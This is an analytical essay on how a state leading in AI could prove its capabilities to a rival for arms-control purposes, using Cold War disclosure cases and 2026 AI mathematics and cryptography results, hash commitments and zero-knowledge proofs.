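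The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and moved its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. By the 1980s they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines however much they learned, so admirals began to talk about the capability in public, including in testimony to Congress. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a naval strategy from that decade that explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines.

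In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long quoted a former American policymaker who said they had wanted "to show the Soviets the mountain", meaning all of American military industry, and convince them it was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

The change from secrecy to openness fits the theory well, but it could also have happened because Walker had already shown Moscow that its submarines were vulnerable, so American admirals had less to hide.

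### Copying as well as countering

A rival can also copy what it sees. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), including Green and Long, debate this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*. The risk matters because a capability can be hard to counter but easy to copy. For instance, a rival cannot stop the leader's model from designing better chips, but it can train its own model to do the same.

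Green and Long's second variable can be stretched to cover this case if copying counts as another way for the rival to respond. The leader then has to estimate how long copying would take with and without the demonstration. If a demonstration lets the rival reach the same ability in three months instead of four, the leader loses a month. It may be reasonable to accept that loss to secure an agreement, but foolish to accept it just for publicity.

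### Peacetime, crises and treaty talks

Long argued in the interview that peacetime is the best time to reveal secret capabilities. In a major war, a state simply uses what it has. In a crisis, it can make a rival back down by revealing a capability, but unless it locks in the political gain, the rival can fix its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later.

Lewis had further reasons to doubt that revealing a capability would help in a crisis. The people who understand a technical revelation tend to be junior staff, and its importance may get distorted on the way up to the leaders who decide. The dispute that caused the crisis also remains, even if the new weapon changes the military balance. He thought a revelation would work only if it were shocking, credible and easy for top leaders to understand, and few capabilities are all three. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in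 the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for revelations in a crisis. They say a state might reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Talks about an AI regime would take place in peacetime, but the leader would still need to lock in what it gained, as it would in a crisis. A rival could accept limits after an alarming demonstration, spend a year learning from what it saw, and then leave. The leader can reduce this risk by revealing its evidence in stages, each after the rival has taken a step it can't easily reverse, such as letting inspectors install monitoring equipment in its data centres.

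### A stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a state reveal what a force can do, such as hit ships from a given distance, but hide the technical data behind it. The United States did roughly this with the F-117, the first aircraft designed to be almost invisible to radar. Mahnken (2020) tells the aircraft's history in detail in *Selective Disclosure*.

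The American press reported in 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for research on stealth aircraft. In August 1980 the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, announced the technology and said that it "alters the military balance significantly", partly because an election was coming and critics were attacking the government for cancelling a bomber. The first stealth combat aircraft, the F-117, entered service in October 1983. In 1986 Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, kept it out of an air raid on Libya because he didn't want to reveal it, and the Pentagon didn't admit that it existed until November 1988. For eight years, Moscow knew that the Americans had stealth technology but had no official confirmation that they were using it in combat aircraft.

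According to Green and Long's 2017 essay, the United States also fed the Soviets misleading details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. The United States could judge this unusually well because Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed Soviet radars, had spied for it from 1977 to 1985. An AI leader without a source like him would have to guess how fast its rival could respond.

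Whether the disclosure succeeded depends on what Washington wanted from it. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defence budget grew by 8% a year. This pleased American strategists, because the money might otherwise have gone into attack. A government that wants its rival to accept limits on AI would count a similar rise in spending as a failure, because it wants less of a race. Mahnken himself doubts that the approach would work on China, whose economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was.

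His other well-documented case is the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests in 1983 and 1984 of an interceptor meant to destroy a nuclear missile's warhead in flight. The Pentagon planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would mistake a near miss for a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. Officials announced that the fourth test was a success. They had removed the explosives before it, but they had also illuminated the target, which made it easier for the interceptor's infrared sensors to find.

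The Pentagon dropped the deception plan partly because the early misses had made it hard to present the system as reliable, and partly because the plan was hard to manage and tied up staff. The reason that matters most for an AI leader is that the Soviets would have thought less of American technology generally if they had discovered the trick.

Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously. But Mahnken's evidence is about President Reagan's speeches and America's general reputation for technology, so it is hard to tell whether the test made any difference.

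The fourth test has an obvious AI counterpart, in which a model really does solve the problem shown, but only after its developers have picked a problem that suits it or secretly given it a hint. An observer would learn much more if the rival chose the task.

Mahnken lists five things to consider before revealing a capability: how much it matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly the rival could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how soon the leader could take its next step. The last favours openness in AI more than in most military fields. The F-117 was still flying combat missions sixteen years after it entered service, whereas an AI leader may have a better model in a few months. The leader loses little by revealing an ability that its rival is about to acquire anyway. If it can prove how long it has had that ability, it also provides good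 evidence of its lead.

### Where the Smyth Report drew the line

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. Its author, the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, had started work in 1944, more than a year before anyone knew the bomb would explode. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, traces one motive for publication to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government and thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy.

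General Groves feared that the about 500,000 people who had worked on the project would leak its secrets bit by bit unless they had clear limits. The Smyth Report set those limits, since they could now discuss anything in it and nothing else. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* quotes Groves's foreword, which threatened anyone who disclosed more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". A diary entry reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), apparently Stimson's, calls a careful official statement "the lesser evil", since it would "take the stage away from the others".

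In the spring of 1945 Groves, Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, drew up the first rules for declassifying information about the bomb. Information could go into the report if it was already known, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Tolman then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph.

The secrecy rules for the Smyth Report let through much more physics than chemistry or engineering, because scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics. Smyth admitted in the preface to the book edition, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that secrecy had affected "both the detailed content and general emphasis". Wellerstein thinks the physicists' high opinion of their own field also contributed to the emphasis on physics. A reader would get a misleading idea of where most of the difficulty in building the bomb lay.

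In 1962, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth gave two examples of major secrets he had left out of the report. One was the design of the barriers used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate types of uranium. The other was that xenon, a by-product of the reactors at Hanford, Washington, absorbed neutrons and nearly stopped the reactors from working. But the first edition had hinted at the xenon problem in a passage on "poisoning" that Groves later cut.

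Capable outsiders could also fill in some of the gaps. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. They submitted it in 1946, but security concerns delayed publication until 1948. Officials also persuaded them to drop a discussion of implosion, which means squeezing plutonium with explosives.

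Smyth thought none of this mattered much compared with what Hiroshima had revealed, that "an atomic bomb could be made". Any great industrial country could then make one eventually. He judged that further secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but that by 1962 the delay no longer seemed very important. He was defending his own report, but the argument is reasonable for a weapon that would matter for generations. It is much less reassuring for an AI leader, whose entire lead may be shorter than the delay Smyth was willing to give up.

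Groves's line between what to publish and what to keep secret would also be different for AI today. He could publish the physics safely because a rival still had to build enormous factories. An AI rival has already built its data centres, so it might be able to use a good idea within weeks.

### Four things an AI demonstration can leak

A demonstration can show a rival that a result is possible, which line of research led to it, how much computing power it took, and what method was used.

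Every convincing demonstration reveals that the capability is possible, because that is what the leader is trying to prove. How much this helps the rival depends on how much the rival doubted it beforehand. Hiroshima ended real uncertainty about whether an atomic bomb would work. But a rival learns little from a model that does somewhat longer tasks than the last one, beyond what it could have predicted from the trend.

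Learning which line of research works can save a rival months. Suppose the rival sees four plausible lines, each needing three months, and has enough chips to pursue only one at a time. It will find the right one after three, six, nine or twelve months, which averages seven and a half. A hint that identifies the right one therefore saves it four and a half months on average. A rival with four times as many chips could try all four at once, so the hint would save it money but no time. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so American hints about direction probably help China more than Chinese hints help the United States.

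Revealing how much computing power the leader used can either discourage or encourage a rival. If the leader needed far more chips than the rival owns, the rival learns that it would need many more to catch up. If the leader needed few, the rival learns that it already has enough. A leader would therefore like to publish high figures and hide low ones, but a rival that understands this will assume that an unpublished figure is low.

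The method includes the training data, the training procedure and the tools around the model. If the demonstration is an attack, the method also includes the flaw it exploits. Learning the method usually helps the rival most, though the rival may close much of the gap by copying the model's answers, without learning how the leader trained the model.

A rough ranking of common demonstrations, from least revealing to most, might look like this:

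| Demonstration | Direction | Computing power | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof that a secret result exists | Little | None | None |
| Score from an outside tester on secret tasks | Little | Little | None |
| Published result that anyone can check | Some | Little | Little |
| Supervised session in which the rival sets the tasks | Some | Some | Little |
| Months of unsupervised access | Some | Some | Much, through copied answers |
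| Full records of the model's reasoning | Much | Some | Much |
| Release of the model's weights | Much | Much | The rival gets the model itself |

How much a demonstration reveals depends on its details. A published proof of a theorem contains the mathematical argument but not the training that enabled a model to find it. A published attack on a computer system gives the system's owner the information needed to fix it. Developers can also publish less than the full result. Google proved that it had a certain quantum circuit without showing the design, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms.

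The ranking matters mostly for private models. If a company already sells access to a model, the rival can test it at length, and a formal demonstration of the same model reveals almost nothing more. Leaks also add up, as the separate spy reports on American bomb materials did in 1945. Before each AI demonstration, the leader needs to consider what it would reveal when combined with everything the rival has already seen.

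Demonstrations that leak less may also be less impressive. A cryptographic proof, for example, may satisfy a rival's mathematicians but not impress its president. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships, which had far better technology, looked weaker because their missiles were hidden inside the hull.

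### What inspectors would see

A successful demonstration would lead to an inspection regime, and inspectors would see more than the demonstration had shown. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that enough transparency to verify an arms agreement can also make the inspected state more vulnerable. The Soviet Union had reason to fear this from the survey the Baruch Plan demanded.

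Both sides of an AI agreement would take a risk by disclosing information. A list of data centres would help an attacker, and an inspector who read the leader's training code would learn the method that the leader had kept out of every demonstration. How much inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement limits. They could check a cap on computing power by counting chips and measuring electricity use, which would reveal how much computing power each side has but little about how each side uses it. Checking a ban on a particular training method would probably require them to look at the training itself.

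## Public results, outside witnesses and costly actions

A leader that knows what it can safely reveal still needs evidence that a weaker side could not produce. It can publish a result that anyone can check, let outsiders watch its models at work, or take a step that would make no sense if its claims were false. In the first week of December 2026, two American AI companies and the US government did all three to a small extent when they disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

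### Solving a famous problem

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published the answer to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. The problem concerns linear transformations, which are rules for moving every point of a space in a regular way. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every such transformation (over the complex numbers) maps some line into itself, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Hilbert spaces can have infinitely many dimensions but keep the ordinary notions of length and angle. The open question was whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. An unreleased research version of Anthropic's model Claude constructed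 a transformation that doesn't, so the answer is no.

Checking the answer took days. Anthropic released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outsiders rebuilt the proof on their own machine and ran it through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it. They also confirmed that Anthropic had translated the question correctly, because a computer can verify only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in a more general kind of space in the 1980s, so an answer about the wrong space would not have been new. As a control, the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes the statement false, and the proof then failed.

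A bluffer could produce a result like this only by finding a correct proof some other way, and generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. A rival can check the proof, but checking it doesn't reveal who found it. Anthropic credits its model and says that its researchers read, confirmed and tidied up the work. One such result could conceivably come from a brilliant mathematician employed by the lab, but that explanation becomes much harder to believe when results keep coming in many fields. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, discusses a list of 376 mathematical papers that OpenAI had released by October.

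Published results show the best a model has done, which may be much better than what it usually does. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem and its owner tries it on 300 of them, it has a 95% chance of solving at least one. A model with a 50% chance on each problem has about the same chance of solving at least one out of four. A rival that sees only the success can't tell these two models apart, although the second would be far more useful in a war or a research race. The leader could show which kind of model it has by announcing its list of problems beforehand and reporting every failure.

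A general may also doubt that a proof about a transformation without invariant subspaces is relevant to him. The ability to reason through a hard proof probably carries over to some military problems, but the leader would need other evidence to persuade him of that. He also can't tell from the proof alone how far ahead the leader is. He learns a good deal more about that if his own side's best models had worked on the same problem for months and failed than if nobody had asked them to try.

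### The attack on HAWK

Four months earlier Anthropic had published a result closer to a government's concerns. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. It had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

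HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this could be done until Mythos found one. This cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

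This attack is easy to check because it is code that can be run. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the code takes a few hours to run against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. A sceptic can generate a new key pair, hand over the public key, and see whether the attacker returns the secret key, which a bluffer would have practically no chance of guessing.

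Anthropic's other result that day shows how much this matters. Mythos also sped up an attack on a cut-down version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. AES is the standard cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. The faster attack would still need about 2⁸⁹ operations and 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted under the victim's key, so nobody can run it. The model found it in a week, but two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Green doubts whether the speed-up would survive if someone worked out all the details. A rival government would need its own cryptographers to go through the paper, and they might reasonably remain unsure.

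No one was using HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the whole attack without endangering anybody. Experts had tried and failed to break it for years, which gave outsiders an idea of how hard the problem was. Birch reports, citing another site, that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Their confirmation is better evidence than a friendly expert's praise would have been, because they had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake.

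The result still leaves a rival plenty of room for doubt. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and a flaw in a little-used scheme may not mean much for the ones armies rely on. Green points out that the attack used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. A rival might conclude that it could do the same with patience and a fairly good model, especially after reading that the work cost only $100,000. Anthropic also released the model's reasoning on AES and the prompts that had kept it working, which gave anyone who wanted to copy the approach a good place to start.

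### What a visitor can vouch for

Some abilities can't be demonstrated in a paper, either because publication would give them away or because what matters is how reliably the model performs. The leader can instead invite an outside witness to observe them. The rival then has to judge how the witness would have reported a failure.

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a rival starts with a 30% belief that the leader is strong. The leader's own government evaluators endorse 95% of true claims but also 60% of false ones, because they are loyal or see only what the company shows them. Their endorsement raises the rival's belief to 40%. An expert from the rival's side endorses 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Her endorsement would raise the rival's belief from 30% to 87%, even though she is more likely than the government evaluators to reject a true claim.

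The American and British government AI institutes that tested Kimi K3 had the skill to examine a model closely, but officials in Beijing would hardly accept their word on an American one. An ally of the leading country is somewhat more independent, but less so if it relies on the leader for information. The rival's own experts are the most believable witnesses, provided they report honestly to their government. The Soviet observer who called the Bikini tests a flop may have been pretending to be unimpressed in front of his American hosts.

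North Korea provides the best-known modern precedent for inviting an expert from the other side. In January 2004 its officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, a glass jar containing what they said was plutonium metal. They seemed to regard it as proof of a nuclear deterrent, but Hecker told them it wasn't. A deterrent would also require them to build a working device and fit it to a delivery system.

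On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a new plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. He had expected to see a few small groups of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. From an observation area, he saw more than a thousand in neat rows, and a control room he found astonishingly modern. His hosts said there were 2,000 centrifuges. Officials in Washington took his report seriously because he knew what a real plant looked like, and because he had shown in 2004 that he wouldn't claim more than the evidence supported.

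Even so, Hecker could not confirm that the centrifuges were running or that they were making low-enriched fuel for a reactor, as his hosts told him. International inspectors had been at Yongbyon until April 2009, so the North Koreans had fitted out the plant in about a year and a half. Hecker thought they could not have worked so fast without practising somewhere else, which his hosts had not told him. A good witness may notice more than the host intended. In AI, an expert might use the speed of a model's answers to estimate how much computing power it needs.

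The visit made North Korea's enrichment programme much harder to doubt, but this did not lead to lasting limits on the programme. In February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States promised food aid. The deal collapsed within weeks, after North Korea announced a satellite launch.

A visitor to an AI laboratory has a harder job than Hecker did, because a screen of text is much easier to fake than a hall of centrifuges. Human experts in the next room could be writing the answers, or the developers could have prepared them in advance. Visitors therefore need to bring their own tasks and set a time limit. If they draw 20 tasks at random from a secret pool, each a full day's work for an expert, and the model finishes all 20 within an hour, hidden experts are unlikely to have done the work. The result would also measure the model's reliability, which a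 proof of a famous theorem would not. The visitors could be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 86% of the time on tasks of that sort.

The tasks still have to resemble whatever the rival fears. Visitors who bring mathematics problems will learn only how well the model does mathematics, and few governments would let a foreign expert watch a model attack a realistic military network. The visitors also cannot know what the leader's other models can do, or whether the leader let them test its best one.

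### Actions that would be foolish for a bluffer

A leader can also send costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines these as statements or actions that harm the sender if it backs down or breaks its word, and sorts those used in AI into four types. That definition suits promises and threats. A government that wants to prove its strength needs a signal that would harm mainly a weak sender, so each type has to work somewhat differently.

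| Type of signal | CSET's example, showing intent | A version that could show capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment | A pledge to test and evaluate models | A public promise to solve problems that the rival will choose |
| Sunk costs: a price paid at the start | Large investments in test facilities | A hard result that is cheap only for the owner of a strong model |
| Installment costs: a price paid over time | Continuing verification and chip accounting | A fresh demonstration every few months |
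| Reducible costs: a price paid at the start that later actions can offset | Investment in models whose workings people can understand | Expensive protection against a weakness that the leader claims to have found |

Tying hands carries over well to AI. A leader might announce that by 1 March its model will solve at least five of twenty problems chosen by the rival's academy of sciences. A weak leader would be reluctant to make this promise because it would probably fail in public. A strong leader also takes a risk, since badly chosen problems or a technical fault could make it look weak.

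Sunk costs are poor signals of an AI lead if everybody pays the same price. A data centre worth $50 billion shows that its owner is rich and has many chips, which is relevant to an AI race, but it is weak evidence of how good the owner's models are. In the earlier example, a weak leader had more to gain from being believed than a strong one, so it would be more willing to pay. The cost of the HAWK attack, however, depended on ability. Anthropic paid about $100,000, whereas a company without a similarly capable model would have had to employ cryptographers for an unknown number of years.

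Installment costs suit AI because demonstrations go out of date quickly. They can also make up for a weak test. In the earlier example, strong leaders passed a demonstration 90% of the time and weak ones could fake it 60% of the time, so one success raised the rival's belief only from 30% to 39%. Three successes in a row would raise it to 59%, and five to 76%. This works only if each of a bluffer's attempts succeeds or fails independently. If the bluffer has found a trick that always works, later successes add nothing to the first. Even strong leaders would pass all five only 59% of the time, so a rival should look at the overall success rate rather than insist on a perfect run.

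Reducible costs are the most interesting for secret capabilities. A leader that has found a dangerous weakness in technology it uses itself has good reason to spend heavily on replacing that technology. A bluffer that did the same would spend as much and gain no protection. The rival can observe the replacement without learning what the weakness is. But the spending proves much less if there are other good reasons to make the change.

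CSET also warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may weigh the costs differently from governments. Both warnings apply to the events of December 2026, when officials and companies were addressing the people who run computer systems, but any foreign government could also listen.

### Six days in December

Outsiders looked for clues in what was missing from published research before anyone announced anything. In October Birch noticed that OpenAI's long list of mathematical papers contained no cryptography, and he asked why a company that could break important codes would tell anyone. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it.

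On Monday 30 November, Anthropic released research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The result was theoretical and had no practical use. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, joked in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. People mistook the result for the subject of the government's warning, which caused a good deal of confusion over the next few days.

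That warning came on 2 December, the same day as the invariant subspace proof. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government and protects its secret networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the advice that night.

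Within hours, cryptographers were trying to work out the secret from the guidance. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for all elliptic curves except two large ones. It did not ask them to look for RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects behind much of today's encryption, and the most common ones use 256-bit numbers. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no great advance in quantum hardware.

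Others read the same list more cautiously. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, observed that the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA with long keys, so he would have expected both on the list even without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, added that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm's omission doesn't mean it is insecure. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. In posts that Tsai (2026) collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he called the matter "a big deal" and told people to assume it affected both RSA and elliptic curves. He may have known something that Valsorda didn't, or he may only have wanted people to act quickly.

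On Thursday 3 December Britain confirmed the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse expected it to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the most important systems.

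NIST published a short statement late the same day, promising a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings at all.

Bitcoin, whose owners prove ownership with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell to its lowest price in two years, Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. Traders evidently took the warning seriously, but they had no more access to the mathematics than anyone else. Some may have sold only because they expected others to sell, and a false rumour could have had the same effect. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

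Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on Saturday 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's new standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and would finish the critical ones sooner.

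A day later, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The two anonymous sources said the agency was considering rules that would let it see important findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. One of them said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind.

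### What a rival could infer

A foreign intelligence service could be fairly sure by 5 December that the companies had found something real. A bluff would have required two competing companies, three American agencies and a British one to keep to the same story, and a single defector could have exposed it. Anthropic had also shown with HAWK that its models could do original work in this field, which makes the later claim easier to believe. CSET notes that compatible messages from public and private leaders can make a commitment more credible, and these messages agreed on the main points.

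The service should be less sure that the discovery was large, because American and British officials already wanted everyone to adopt the new standards and some were struggling to get people to hurry. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that a 1 January deadline for the NSA's own requirements was already approaching. Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that Britain's deadlines "aren't optional". Officials in that position may be tempted to play up a modest finding, though they would be much less likely to invent one.

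British confirmation was weaker evidence than a separate discovery would have been. Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had concluded that the finding was valid. British mathematicians may have checked the argument themselves, which would make his statement a second expert opinion, or they may have relied on the NSA's assessment. Either way, the Chinese government would probably treat two such close allies as one witness. According to Soghoian, many cryptographers also mistrust the NSA, so its word alone would do little to convince some of the people best able to judge the finding.

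The companies' move to new standards is harder to dismiss. Bringing a migration forward by years takes engineers away from other work and may cause failures, and a company that had found nothing would get little in return. Outsiders can check part of it, because anyone who connects to a public server can see which encryption methods it offers. But the companies had other reasons to move, including the approach of quantum computers and government pressure, so the migration shows that they took the threat seriously, not that AI had created all of it.

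The timetable also hints at how serious the weakness is. A company that expected attackers to read its traffic next week would not plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and Britain would not keep its 2030 deadline. Together with the warning to the most secret networks, this suggests that the attack is very expensive, still incomplete, or mainly a threat to messages that must stay secret for decades. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. An adversary could record the encrypted messages now and read them once the attack improves. This reading of the timetable is only an inference, and a rival that took it as fact could be badly wrong about its own safety.

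Rival researchers could also learn from the disclosure where to look. Two companies had reached such findings separately, so the discovery probably did not depend on one lucky run, and a third company with models of similar strength might well make it too. The researchers also knew that the flaw was mathematical and affected widely used methods but not the new standards. If Valsorda's guess was right, they could concentrate on one family of curves. Soghoian expects foreign companies to continue the research that American ones have stopped, and told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". If the lead in this field is about 90 days, a two-month pause uses up most of it.

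### What a rival could not check

A sceptic could run the code for HAWK, but in December there was no code to run, and the people who had seen the evidence could not discuss it. Soghoian understands that they were sworn to secrecy. He describes academic cryptographers, who would have been the best independent witnesses, as largely silent.

The most important missing fact was the size of the improvement. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him a widely used 256-bit curve was "broken", but he added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if any attack is clearly faster than its designers said was possible. The best attack previously known on such a curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cutting that to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major mathematical result but useless for spying, while cutting it to 2⁶⁰ would let a well-funded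 government read other people's messages. The published statements are consistent with either improvement, and even with a discovery unrelated to those curves.

A rival also couldn't tell how much of the work the models had done. The companies wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could mean that a model worked alone for a weekend or that a team of specialists used it for months. They didn't disclose the number of failed attempts, the computing power used, or whether the models could find weaknesses in another algorithm. All of these would matter more to a military planner than the one discovery.

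Even a full description of the attack might not have demonstrated a lead. If a Chinese laboratory had already found the same weakness, its government would have had strong reason to keep that secret, and would have learned from the announcement that the Americans had only caught up. Soghoian raises a similar question about the NSA, which may have known about the weaknesses before the AI companies did. The companies also chose to withhold the dates on which the American models found the weaknesses, and any estimate of the lead in months would have to start from those dates.

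## Proving a capability without revealing the method

Publishing an attack can convince a rival, but it also gives the attack away. An announcement without details leaves the rival unsure whether the claim is true. Two cryptographic tools, hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, can make a claim more credible than a bare announcement while revealing less than full publication. In 2026, Anthropic made hash commitments to thousands of software flaws, and Google published a zero-knowledge proof about a new attack on encryption.

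### Sealing a file with a hash

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" produces a string that begins 185f8db3 and has no visible connection to the first. A laptop computes these strings almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its string or to find two files with the same string.

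To make a commitment, the leader publishes the string now and the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the published string. If they match, the leader had that file when it published the string. The file has to be hard to guess. If it contains only "yes" or "no", the rival can hash both words and see which one matches. The leader should therefore add a long random number to a short file before hashing it.

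Anthropic started doing this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and more than 99% had no patch yet, so the company could not describe them safely. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published hashes of some of the reports and working attacks. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. They also acknowledged that a hash shows nothing about a file's contents, and that their files "could be empty".

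The list has since grown into a public ledger. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 7,349 commitments. It had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, of which the projects had patched 629. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, it publishes only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, it adds the severity, and it names the software only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then download the full record and check it against the hash, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

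Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. Without a rule like this, a leader could cheat like a dishonest tipster who seals all 1,024 possible sets of winners for ten tennis matches and opens only the correct one. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared on the site. A rival should therefore count only from the day it could first have copied the hash.

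An opened commitment can measure a lead. If a rival finds a flaw on 1 June and the leader then opens a hash published on 7 April, the leader was at least 55 days ahead on that flaw. But the file doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw, and the hash provides almost no evidence until the leader opens it. That wait can be up to 135 days, so it could outlast the whole American lead, which some estimates put at about three months.

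### Proving something about a hidden file

A zero-knowledge proof lets the leader convince the rival now and keep the file secret indefinitely. Cryptographers invented the idea in the mid-1980s, Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. In the original version, one person questioned another and grew more confident with each answer.

Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red, because Anna has told him only things he already knew.

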